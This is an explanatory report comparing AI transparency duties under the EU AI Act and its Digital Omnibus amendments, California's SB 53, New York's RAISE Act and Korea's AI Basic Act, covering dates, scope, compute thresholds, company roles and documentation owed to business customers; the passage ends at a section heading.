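# Transparency duties for AI in four laws: the EU AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Korea's AI Basic Act

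## The four laws and their dates

Transparency duties for artificial intelligence are legal obligations to disclose information about an AI system. They can require a company to tell callers that they are talking to a machine, explain how a loan decision was made, or state what it will do if its newest model could help someone build a weapon. The European Union, California, New York and South Korea have each passed a law with such duties. The EU and Korean laws cover ordinary products, from chatbots to hiring software. The two American laws apply only to developers of frontier models, meaning models trained with an exceptionally large amount of computing power, and address catastrophic risks such as a single incident that kills more than fifty people.

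What a company has to write depends largely on who will read it. A business that buys an AI system, or builds on one, needs technical information to use it properly. People who chat with an AI or watch a video made with one need a short notice at the time. Someone denied a job or a loan after an AI-assisted decision (an affected person) wants reasons. The public can read whatever a developer posts on its website, and regulators receive some material that nobody else sees, such as incident reports. The EU law imposes duties toward all five groups. Korea's duties are mostly toward users and affected persons. The state laws require disclosure to the public and to regulators, so a business customer in California can read the published documents but receives nothing written specifically for it.

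### The AI Act and the Digital Omnibus

The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted the EU AI Act in June 2024. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties start in stages. It sorts AI systems by the risk they pose to health, safety and fundamental rights.

Article 50 sets out the duties toward people who encounter AI or its output. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), these duties are meant to reduce impersonation, deception, misinformation, manipulation and fraud. Two of the four duties apply to providers, the companies that develop an AI system, or have it developed, and put it on the market under their own name. Providers must build systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, and must mark AI-made content with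 a signal that software can detect. The other two apply to deployers, the organisations that use a system under their own authority. Deployers must tell people when a system is reading their emotions or sorting them by biometric traits, and must put a visible or audible label on deepfakes and on some AI-written texts about matters of public interest.

The Act has separate, more demanding rules for high-risk systems. These systems are either used for purposes listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, or part of products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts. The high-risk rules contain much of what the Act requires companies to tell business customers and affected people.

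The high-risk rules for Annex III systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but by late 2025 the technical standards that would show companies how to comply were late, and so were many of the national authorities that would supervise them. In November 2025 the Commission, the EU's executive, proposed an amending law to move the deadline. Negotiators reached a political agreement in May 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, and Parliament and the Council adopted the text in June. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), or Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the rules had been due to apply.

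The Omnibus postponed the rules for Annex III systems by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027, and those for Annex I products by a year, to 2 August 2028. The high-risk rules will apply to systems already on the market by those dates only if their design changes significantly. If one unit of a given type and model is lawfully on sale before the date, later units of the same design also count as already on the market. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Providers of hiring tools therefore have a reason to put them on the market before December 2027 and then avoid significant design changes. Article 50 still applies to older systems, so an old recruitment chatbot must tell applicants that it is a machine. Article 86, which gives affected persons a right to an explanation, is outside the postponed chapter, so its date is arguable.

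### What happened to the marking duty

The Omnibus postpones the EU's marking duty, Article 50(2), to December 2026 only for systems already on the market before 2 August 2026. Many summaries describe the delay much too broadly. The law firm Akin's *Guidelines on Transparency Obligations Under the EU AI Act* (2026) gives 2 August 2026 as the start date of Article 50 but excepts every system that generates synthetic audio, images, video or text. The Future of Privacy Forum writes in one place that the Omnibus postpones Article 50(2), although its list of dates correctly mentions only "certain existing AI systems". The Council of the EU's press release *Artificial Intelligence* gives the new deadline for "providers" in general and puts the grace period at three months, although the Regulation gives four.

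The amendment adds Article 111(4), which gives extra time only to providers whose generative systems were on the market before 2 August 2026, and only for the marking duty in Article 50(2). A company that launched an image generator on 3 August had to mark its output from the first day. Deployers got no extra time for labelling deepfakes. For systems that both converse and generate content, the European Commission confirms that the extension covered only marking, and that the notice telling people they are dealing with AI was due on 2 August.

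The extension ran out on 2 December 2026, so old and new systems now face the same marking rule. The error still matters to anyone checking what companies did in the autumn. A generator released in September without marking was already in breach, while the provider of one released in June had until 2 December to comply. The duties to mark and label do not apply to content made before 2 August 2026. However, a text on a matter of public interest that AI wrote in July may need a label if it was published in August or later, because for texts the date of publication counts.

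On the same day, the EU also began banning AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Marking such an image as AI-generated does not make it lawful.

### California and New York

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill by California Senator Scott Wiener that would have set up a regulatory framework to prevent catastrophic harm from the most powerful models. Newsom also convened a working group of experts, which published its final report in June 2025. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed that report. In an analysis for legislators, *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the bill as "much narrower than its predecessor" and said it relied on transparency to keep developers safe and accountable.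 Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a frontier model. Large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million, must also publish a safety framework describing how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. The law sets no standard that the risk controls must meet.

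An earlier version of SB 53 would have made public developers' risk assessments of models they use internally. After late bargaining, the final text requires developers to send only summaries, in confidence, to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the summaries are exempt from California's public records law. Legislators also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, so outside readers must rely mostly on the developer's own account and whatever it chooses to report about third-party testing.

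New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, on the understanding that the legislature would soon pass them in a separate bill, known as a chapter amendment. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amendment adopted California's thresholds for computing power and revenue and aligned key definitions with California's, so descriptions of the act from 2025 are unreliable on what developers will have to do.

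Much of the RAISE Act's final wording on safety frameworks and transparency reports comes straight from California's SB 53, according to the law firm Wiley Rein in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The larger differences concern the regulator. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Large developers must also file ownership statements. The incident reports and ownership statements go to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services. Wiley Rein adds that a second state standard is in tension with the Trump administration's push for a single federal law.

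### South Korea

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024 and the government promulgated it in January 2025, so sources date it to either year. The law is largely meant to promote the AI industry. Korean lawmakers describe it as 80 to 90 percent promotion, according to Lee (2026) in *South Korea's AI Basic Act*.

Lee ties the rest to harms that Koreans had already seen. In 2021 a chatbot called iLuda turned abusive, and its makers suspended it within two weeks of launch. In 2024 Telegram users made sexually explicit deepfakes, mostly of minors. During the 2025 presidential election, AI-generated pictures showed the candidate Lee Jae-myung bowing to a statue of Mao Zedong. Those pictures came too late to have prompted the Act, though officials were still working out its details.

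The disclosure duties apply to AI business operators, which are businesses that develop AI or offer products and services that use it. They must tell users in advance when a product or service uses generative AI or high-impact AI, the Act's term for AI in listed areas where it may significantly affect life, physical safety or basic rights. They must also label generated output. Operators of high-impact AI must prepare explanations of how it reaches its results, and Lee reports that they must post their risk plans and user-protection measures on their websites.

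Much of the Act's detail is in an Enforcement Decree, which came late. The Ministry of Science and ICT missed its own target of June 2025. It published a first draft on 8 September and a revised one on 12 November, ten weeks before the Act was due to apply. In a December survey of 101 AI startups by the industry group Startup Alliance, 98 percent said they did not feel ready. Civil society groups complained instead that the Act protects people too little, and the national human rights commission warned that vague wording in the decree would leave loopholes. The startups and civil society groups were partly complaining about the same thing, because the decree largely lets the ministry decide which systems count as high-impact.

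Korea's AI Basic Act and its decree took effect on 22 January 2026. *South Korea AI Basic Act*, from the US International Trade Administration, lists ministry guidelines on five subjects, including generative AI transparency and the test for high-impact AI. It also notes that the ministry is mostly holding off on fines for at least the first year.

The Assembly has kept amending the Act. Changes on public purchasing of AI and support for vulnerable groups took effect on 21 July 2026 (이데일리, *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는*, 2026). A further amendment, on sharing training data from government projects, passed in October (이, *과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과…데이터 연계·개방 의무화*, 2026). Neither amendment has much to do with disclosure, but some of the pending bills do. *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, iNews24, 2026) counted nine amendment bills from a few weeks of summer 2026, all of them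 undecided in early August. One would require AI developers to add machine-readable marks to output and service businesses to label it for people, roughly as the EU divides these duties. Another would exempt simple editing, such as colour correction, from labelling.

### The dates in one place

The EU dates below follow the amended text of the Act, as reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, and the transitional rules in Article 111.

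| Date | Law | What starts to apply |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | EU AI Act | Duties of providers of general-purpose AI models (for models on the market before this date: 2 August 2027) |
| 1 January 2026 | California SB 53 | Safety frameworks, transparency reports, incident reports |
| 22 January 2026 | Korea AI Basic Act | The Act and its decree, including notices and labels |
| 2 August 2026 | EU AI Act | Article 50: AI notices, machine marking by new systems, notices of emotion recognition and biometric categorisation, labels on deepfakes and certain texts |
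| 2 December 2026 | EU AI Act | Machine marking by generative systems on the market before 2 August 2026 |
| 1 January 2027 | New York RAISE Act | Safety frameworks, transparency reports, incident reports, ownership statements |
| 2 December 2027 | EU AI Act | High-risk rules for Annex III uses, such as hiring and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | EU AI Act | High-risk rules for Annex I products, such as medical devices |

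Korea's Act came later than the EU's, but its duties for high-impact AI are now in force, while the Omnibus has left most of the EU's rules for comparable systems a year or more away.

### Which texts bind

Companies in these jurisdictions work from documents with very different legal weight. Statutes are binding, and so are EU regulations, which apply directly in every member state. A regulation's opening recitals explain the legislators' reasons and help courts interpret it, but they create no duties of their own.

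Korea's decree is also binding. The government issues it under powers in the Act to settle points the Act leaves open, such as how large a foreign company must be before it needs a representative in Korea. New York's new office can likewise issue binding regulations, including extra reporting duties. California's legislators, by contrast, removed the Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers, and a state department now sends the legislators recommendations instead.

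Guidelines explain how an authority reads the law. The European Commission states that its own are non-binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the EU AI Act authoritatively. On 20 July 2026 the Commission approved only the content of its guidelines, and the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) makes them applicable only after formal adoption, once translations exist. The Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), a web page last updated on 5 November, describes them as adopted and offers 23 language versions. None of this changed the duties, which come from Article 50 itself. A company would still be unwise to ignore the guidelines, because member states must take them into account when they set and apply penalties. Korea's ministry guidelines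 are also advice on how to comply, and the duties there come from the AI Basic Act and its decree.

About 190 organisations had signed the EU's voluntary code of practice on marking and labelling by the end of July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content*. The Commission has judged the code an adequate way to show compliance with Article 50. Signing offers less than the "legal certainty" the Commission advertises, because such codes have only "limited" legal effect, according to the recitals of the Omnibus, and carry no presumption of conformity, the rule by which a product that meets an official standard counts as lawful until someone shows otherwise.

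Supervision is easier for companies that sign the code. Authorities will focus on whether they follow it, and may count that in their favour when setting a fine. A company that doesn't sign can comply with the law by other means, but the Commission expects it to compare its measures with the code's and explain how they satisfy the law, and warns that it may face more requests for information. This may be reason enough for a small firm to sign.

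California and New York also require a large frontier developer to follow the safety framework it writes for itself. Promises that would be voluntary elsewhere are therefore enforceable in those states, which gives a cautious developer a reason to promise less.

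## Working out which duties apply

A company's duties depend on what its product is, what role the company plays, how much computing power went into training the model, how large the company is, and where people use the system or its output. The California and New York laws don't apply to most companies, because very few train models with enough computing power to be covered. Under the EU and Korean laws, duties depend mostly on the product and the company's role.

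### The product

AI laws distinguish between models and systems. A model is the trained network, and a system is something people can use, such as a chatbot, that contains one or more models. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025) explains that the EU AI Act regulates systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. Article 50 applies only to systems, so its marking duty falls on a company that builds an image app, not on one that only releases the model the app uses.

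The amended EU AI Act defines an AI system as one that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions (Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The European Commission considers out-of-office emails and rule-based quick replies to fall outside this definition.

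The two American laws apply only to foundation models. The California Legislature's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines these as models trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the chapter amendment that rewrote the RAISE Act, uses the same definition. A model built only to forecast the weather falls outside both laws, however much computing power was used to train it.

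Korea's Act defines AI broadly, as the electronic implementation of human abilities such as learning, perception and judgement, but its main duties apply to generative AI, high-impact AI and very large models. Lee summarises the Act's definition of generative AI as AI that imitates the structure and features of its input data to produce text, images, sound or video. One product can belong to several categories. A chatbot that interviews job applicants is both generative and high-impact AI in Korea, and in the EU both Article 50 and the high-risk rules apply to it.

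### High-risk and high-impact uses

The EU classifies a system by its intended purpose, meaning the use that the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system would count as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Banning those uses in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising promotes them.

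This could affect many companies. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) observes that many providers of general-purpose AI advertise their products for recruitment, legal research or public-sector decisions. Another law firm, Addleshaw Goddard, considers the guidelines a strong indication of how the Commission will assess systems and expects national authorities to follow them too.

An AI system is high-risk under Annex I only if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a check by an outside body before sale. The Omnibus narrowed both conditions. AI that only improves convenience, efficiency or quality control is no longer a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Software that shortens waiting times for a lift would therefore not normally be a safety component, but software that controls the lift's brakes would be. A product no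 longer meets the second condition if it needs an outside check only for a reason such as radio interference.

Annex III lists uses in eight areas, and Korea's Act names ten areas. The Korean entries below follow *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The translation predates the amendments of October 2025 and January 2026 that appear in the Ministry of Science and ICT's official listing (2026).

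| Use | EU high-risk system | Korean high-impact AI |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Hiring, promotion, dismissal, monitoring of workers | Evaluations with a significant effect on someone's rights, such as hiring |
| Credit | Creditworthiness and credit scores, except fraud detection | Loan assessments |
| Insurance | Risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance | No separate entry, but may count as a significant evaluation |
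| Education | Admission, assessment and exam monitoring, including universities and vocational training | Student assessment up to secondary school |
| Biometrics | Remote identification, sensitive categorisation, emotion recognition | Criminal investigations and arrests |
| Infrastructure | Safety components in road traffic, digital infrastructure, and water, gas, heating and electricity supply | Energy, drinking water, nuclear facilities, transport |
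| Health | Medical devices (through Annex I), access to public healthcare, emergency triage | Medical devices and healthcare systems |
| Public authority | Benefits, policing, migration, courts, elections | Public bodies' decisions that affect the public, such as checking qualifications |

The EU list is more specific, so a company can usually tell whether its product is on it. Korea's entry for significant evaluations is open-ended and may cover tools that Annex III omits. Korea's government can also add new areas by decree, whereas the European Commission can add new uses only within the eight existing areas.

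Both laws give companies a way out. An Annex III system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it doesn't materially influence a decision. Article 6(3) recognises four such cases:

- The system performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it.
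- It does preparatory work for an assessment.

None of these exceptions applies if the system profiles people, meaning it automatically processes personal data to evaluate things like their work performance or economic situation. Credit-scoring and CV-ranking tools generally do this, so their providers can rarely use the exceptions. A provider that relies on an exception must write down why it applies before the system goes on the market, register the system, and show that assessment to the authorities on request.

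Korea builds the exception into the definition, because AI in a listed area is high-impact only if its effects may be significant. The operator reviews this itself before offering the product and can ask the ministry for confirmation, according to the Korean law firm Shin & Kim (2026). Korea has no rule that automatically makes profiling high-impact, so a low-stakes scoring tool is more likely to be exempt there than in the EU.

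### The company's role

Under the EU AI Act, providers include developers of both AI systems and general-purpose models, even if they give the product away. A public authority that builds a chatbot for its own use is also a provider.

A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority. The European Commission takes this to mean that the deployer is responsible for deciding whether and how to use the system, whether or not it has technical control. A newspaper that produces articles with another company's system is a deployer. Its journalists and any freelancers who work under its control are not separate deployers. A company that builds a generator and makes deepfakes with it is both a provider and a deployer, so it must mark the files and label the deepfakes.

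Deployers can also take on a provider's duties without meaning to. According to the European Commission, this happens when a company puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. A bank could become the provider of a high-risk system without writing any code if it starts using a general-purpose chatbot to score loan applicants.

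Korea has two kinds of AI business operator, and Lee points out that neither matches an EU role. AI development business operators develop AI and provide it to others. AI utilization business operators offer products or services that use a developer's AI. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* notes that individuals and state institutions can be developers too. Some English summaries, including Shin & Kim's, call the two groups "developers" and "deployers", which invites confusion with the EU roles. For example, a start-up that sells a chatbot built on another company's model is a provider in the EU but a utilization operator in Korea.

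Under Korea's AI Basic Act, a company that only receives AI products or services is a user and has no duties. Suppose a Korean film studio uses a commercial video generator to put a living politician's face into a drama. The company that offers the generator is an AI business operator and is responsible for notices and labels. The studio is only a user, so the Act doesn't require it to label the film. In the EU, the studio would be a deployer and have to disclose the deepfake, though in a lighter form if the film is an obviously creative work.

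The EU law also has gaps. A company that commissions an advertisement is not a deployer if it leaves the agency to decide whether and how to use AI. Platforms and broadcasters that only pass on other people's content are not deployers either, although the European Commission encourages them to preserve marks and labels. People who post deepfakes on social media for purely personal reasons have no labelling duty. The tool's provider must still mark the file, but viewers may see no label. Someone who regularly earns money from such posts is acting professionally and loses this exemption.

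The state laws leave out far more companies. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine explains in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) that companies that use, license, host or build applications on other companies' models are not frontier developers. A hospital chain could use a frontier model to run its emergency departments and have no duties under either law.

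### Training compute

Developers measure training compute in floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplying two numbers. For a standard language model, a common estimate is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more per parameter. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, so their estimates should include only the active ones.

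The EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. The provider can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold. California and New York set their threshold ten times higher, at more than 10^26 operations, and do not let developers contest it by arguing about a model's actual risk. Korea's numerical threshold is 10^26 operations or more.

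A model with 4 × 10^11 parameters (400 billion) and 1.5 × 10^13 training tokens (15 trillion) comes out as follows:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations

It is over the EU line but reaches only about a third of the others. A model with five times as many parameters and somewhat more data gives:

6 × (2 × 10^12) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^26 operations

This model exceeds every threshold. In Korea, however, that isn't enough to trigger the duties for very large models. According to Shin & Kim, the decree applies them only if the model also uses cutting-edge AI technology and is likely to have a widespread and significant impact on basic rights. A developer could therefore dispute whether the duties apply even when its model is clearly over the threshold.

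California and New York count later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications by the same developer toward a model's training total. In reinforcement learning, the model improves by receiving scores for its attempts. If a lab trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and then uses 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the model becomes a frontier model in both states. If the lab planned the second stage from the start, it was a frontier developer as soon as training began, because the definition includes anyone who has started training and intends to use that much compute. The EU also counts computing power used to produce synthetic training data, which the state laws don't mention.

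On the most natural reading of the state laws, a start-up that lightly fine-tunes someone else's frontier model is not itself a frontier developer. The laws define a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to cross the threshold, and the original developer's computing power wouldn't count toward the start-up's. This reading is open to some doubt, because the model's own total includes the earlier training.

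The Commission's 2025 guidelines address the same problem for general-purpose models. A company that modifies another's model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. For the smaller model above, that would be 1.2 × 10^25 operations, far more than ordinary fine-tuning uses. The rule covers only models, so a company that retrains a generative system with new data and puts it into service under its own name is still the provider of a new AI system, according to the Commission, and Article 50 applies to it.

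### The company's size

Revenue matters most in California and New York, where a frontier developer is large if its gross revenue exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year. That figure includes the revenue of affiliates, including parent companies and anything under common control, so a small lab inside a large technology group is a large developer. A lab that earned $400 million in 2025 and $900 million in 2026 would become large on 1 January 2027.

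The RAISE Act originally measured a developer's size by spending. It combined the 10^26 threshold with a requirement that computing costs exceed $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The later switch from spending to revenue benefits well-funded labs that have not yet sold much. A lab that spends $300 million of investors' money on a frontier model and earns $20 million a year must publish a basic transparency report but does not need a safety framework. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

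California's Department of Technology must recommend any updates to these definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can check. The current tests are weak on the second point because private companies often publish neither their revenue nor their training compute.

Neither the EU nor Korea exempts small companies from its law as a whole. A two-person start-up can be a "provider" under the EU AI Act or an "AI business operator" under Korea's AI Basic Act. The EU offers smaller companies support and some simplified procedures, and in Korea size matters mainly for foreign companies.

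### Reach across borders

The EU AI Act applies to providers that put systems or models on the EU market, wherever the company is, and to deployers located in the EU. It also applies to providers and deployers elsewhere when people use their system's output in the EU. Under the European Commission's reading of this last rule, incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised use should not by itself bring a foreign provider under the Act if it keeps its system off the EU market. A foreign deployer has to comply if it foresees that its content will circulate in the EU, and posting a deepfake on the open internet is enough. The Act therefore covers an American company as a deployer if it runs an advertisement in Germany with a deepfaked celebrity.

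Korea's Act covers activities abroad that affect the Korean market or Korean users, the employment lawyer Rhim explains in *Understanding South Korea's New AI Law*. It may therefore apply to a multinational that assesses Korean job applicants with software hosted in Ireland. Rhim thinks employers can be operators when they deploy tools that materially affect people's rights, although a company that only uses such a tool looks more like an exempt user.

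Foreign operators without an address or place of business in Korea must appoint a domestic representative if they meet any of these conditions:

- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $681 million) in the previous year
- AI service revenue of at least 10 billion won (about $6.9 million) in the previous year
- an average of more than a million daily Korean users over the last three months of the previous year
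- an earlier fine for violating a corrective order

The representative helps the operator submit safety results, request confirmation of high-impact status and carry out the measures for high-impact AI. The 10 billion won condition is the easiest for a mid-sized company to meet, but lawyers describe it in different ways. Shin & Kim and Eichen, in *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, refer to revenue from AI services, while Rhim refers to domestic sales. A company that sells AI mostly outside Korea should check the decree itself.

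The RAISE Act applies only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in New York State. This excludes very few models, because a model available across the United States will also operate in New York. SB 53 has no express territorial limit, so it may reach developers outside California, as the law firm Morrison Foerster argues in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

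### Exemptions from the laws as a whole

The EU AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and Korea has a similar exemption. The EU also exempts systems and models that serve only scientific research and development. Research and testing before a product reaches the market are exempt too, except for tests in real-world conditions. For example, researchers who study whether people can recognise an AI voice don't have to announce the AI first. If they later offer the same system as a product, it has to comply.

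The EU AI Act exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences unless they are prohibited, high-risk or covered by Article 50. An open-source chatbot therefore needs the same notice as a commercial one. Article 50 doesn't cover software libraries, models or other components that are not AI systems in themselves.

California, New York and Korea have no general exemption for open source. Under the two state laws, a developer deploys a model when it lets others modify or copy it, so a developer that publishes the weights (trained parameters) of a frontier model must also publish a transparency report.

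The RAISE Act exempts accredited colleges and universities in New York State to the extent that they do academic research on AI models. It also exempts Empire AI, the state's research computing consortium. A Massachusetts university whose frontier model runs in New York is not exempt. Morrison Foerster notes that SB 53 has no academic exemption, and many universities have annual revenue above $500 million. A university that trained a frontier model could therefore count as a large frontier developer in California, although few could afford the training run.

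### Four invented firms

The four firms in the table are invented, and all of them do business in the EU, Korea, California and New York.

- The frontier lab, in San Francisco, trained the larger of the two models above. It had revenue of $3 billion last year, sells a chatbot and access to the model, and has no office in Korea.
- The chatbot start-up, in Berlin, has revenue of $2 million. It built a customer-service bot on the lab's model, sells it under its own name and consistently excludes high-risk uses.
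- The bank, in Madrid, buys a credit-scoring tool from a specialist company and uses it to assess loan applicants, including at its Seoul branch.
- The advertising agency, in New York, makes advertisements with a commercial image generator and sells the finished advertisements to clients.

The bank's status in Korea is the hardest to determine. It receives the tool from a vendor, as a user would, but it also offers customers a loan service that uses AI. Shin & Kim give loan screening as an example of an operator's business, though the company in their example also develops its own AI. Until the ministry or a court decides, the bank would be safer treating itself as an operator.

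| Firm | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Korea AI Basic Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier lab | Provider of an AI system and of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Large frontier developer | Large frontier developer | AI development operator; needs a domestic representative; extra safety duties if the model meets the decree's further criteria |
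| Chatbot start-up | Provider of an AI system under Article 50 | No duties | No duties | AI utilization operator offering generative AI; no domestic representative |
| Bank | Deployer of a high-risk system (rules apply from December 2027) | No duties | No duties | Arguable: utilization operator offering high-impact AI, or user without duties |
| Advertising agency | Deployer when it directs its advertisements to the EU; must label deepfakes | No duties | No duties | User without duties |

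## Informing the businesses that use or build on a system

A bank that buys a credit-scoring tool and a start-up that builds its chatbot on a lab's model can both see what goes into the AI and what comes out, but only the supplier knows how it trained and tested its product. Of the four laws, only the EU AI Act spells out what suppliers must tell such customers. Article 13 covers high-risk systems and Article 53 covers general-purpose models. Of the two, only Article 53 applies so far.

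### Instructions for high-risk systems

Under the EU AI Act, a provider must design a high-risk system so that deployers can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions for use that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". The European Commission's *Article 13*, a page of its online edition of the Act, lists what the instructions must contain.

For example, the instructions for a tool that ranks CVs must give the provider's name and contact details and state the tool's intended purpose. If that purpose is ranking applicants for office jobs, an employer knows that the provider does not vouch for using the tool on warehouse staff.

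The instructions must also state the tool's accuracy in testing, the metric used, and the accuracy the employer can expect. They must give the same information for cybersecurity and for robustness, meaning how well the tool handles errors and unusual input. The provider must add anything it knows or can foresee that might change these figures, such as CVs in a language that was rare in the training data. The employer can then compare products before buying and check its own results against the stated figures afterwards. Without them, it would be hard to show that the tool performs worse than promised.

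The instructions must also cover known risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks that arise only from misuse the provider could reasonably foresee. They must describe the measures for human oversight, including any technical features that help staff interpret the output. The employer can use this information to decide how much time a recruiter needs for each ranking, what to check and when to overrule the tool. The provider must also describe the computing resources the system needs, its expected lifetime, its maintenance and updates, and any changes planned at the time of the initial conformity assessment (the check that the system meets the Act's requirements).

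High-risk systems automatically record their operation in logs. Where relevant, the instructions must explain how to collect, store and interpret these logs. The employer can then reconstruct what the tool did if an applicant complains in March about a ranking from January.

Some of the most useful items are conditional. Providers must report performance for particular groups of people, and describe the input or training data, only "when appropriate". They must give information that helps explain or interpret the output only "where applicable". A provider that never tested its hiring tool on older applicants may be tempted to claim that reporting results for this group isn't appropriate. That would be hard to defend, because an employer can't watch for age discrimination without those results.

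Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions. This gives providers a motive to write narrow instructions with many warnings, since a deployer that ignores a warning may itself be breaking the law.

The high-risk rules won't cover existing tools until their design changes significantly. An employer that signs a five-year contract for an existing tool in 2027 may therefore never receive these instructions unless the contract requires them.

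### Suppliers further up the chain

The provider of a high-risk system often depends on suppliers of AI models, tools and components. Article 25(4) of the AI Act, as amended by the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, requires the provider and these suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply fully. Suppliers that offer tools to the public under a free and open-source licence are exempt, but this exemption does not cover general-purpose models.

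Article 25(2) covers customers that become providers themselves, like the bank that scores loan applicants with a general-purpose chatbot. The chatbot's original provider must help the bank, including by giving it, where relevant, technical documentation, information about known limitations and ways the system fails, and access for testing. However, the original provider does not have to help if it clearly specified that its system was not to become high-risk. The bank would then have all the duties of a provider but no right to the documents it needs to meet them. The Omnibus also made breaches of both paragraphs punishable by fines.

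### General-purpose models

Providers of general-purpose models must keep documentation for "downstream providers", the companies that intend to build the model into their own AI systems. The European Commission's *Article 53* says the documentation must give those companies a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and enable them to comply with the Act. The Berlin start-up is entitled to this documentation, but a shop that only uses the start-up's finished chatbot is not.

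The minimum contents are in the European Commission's *Annex XII*:

- the tasks the model is meant for and the kinds of system it can go into
- the acceptable use policy, licence, release date and methods of distribution
- the architecture, the number of parameters, and the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs
- the software, tools and infrastructure needed to integrate the model
- the type and origin of the training data and how the provider curated it

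The annex doesn't mention error rates or test results. A start-up that wants to know how often the model invents facts has to rely on the general standard in Article 53 and argue that it can't understand the model's limitations without that information.

Most of the practical detail is in the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Its Transparency Chapter includes a Model Documentation Form that indicates who should receive each item. Signatories give downstream providers their items without waiting for a request. They give the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models) and national regulators their items only after the AI Office asks, and only what is strictly necessary for the authorities' work at the time.

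| Item in the form | Downstream providers | Authorities, on request |
|---|---|---|
| Intended or restricted uses | Yes | Yes |
| Required hardware and software | Yes | No |
| Number of parameters | A range | Exact figure for the AI Office, a range for national regulators |
| Origin and curation of the data | Yes | Yes |
| Subject areas, regions and languages of the data | No | Yes |
| Measures to detect bias or unsuitable data | No | Yes |
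| Computing power and energy used in training | No | Yes |

The start-up would learn only that the lab's two-trillion-parameter model has "more than a trillion" parameters. Annex XII calls for the number itself, so the code looks more lenient than the law here, and following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The missing information about languages and bias matters more. If the start-up wants to sell its bot to Polish retailers, it won't learn from the form how much Polish was in the training data or what the lab did about bias in that data.

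A downstream provider can, though, request further information that it needs to understand the model or comply with the Act. Signatories promise to provide this, normally within 14 days, as long as doing so doesn't expose trade secrets. They must publish contact details for such requests, keep the documentation current and retain old versions for ten years after the model's release.

Providers of open-source models don't have to prepare documentation for downstream providers if the licence is free and open and the weights, architecture and information on use are public. This exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk.

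### The public summary of training content

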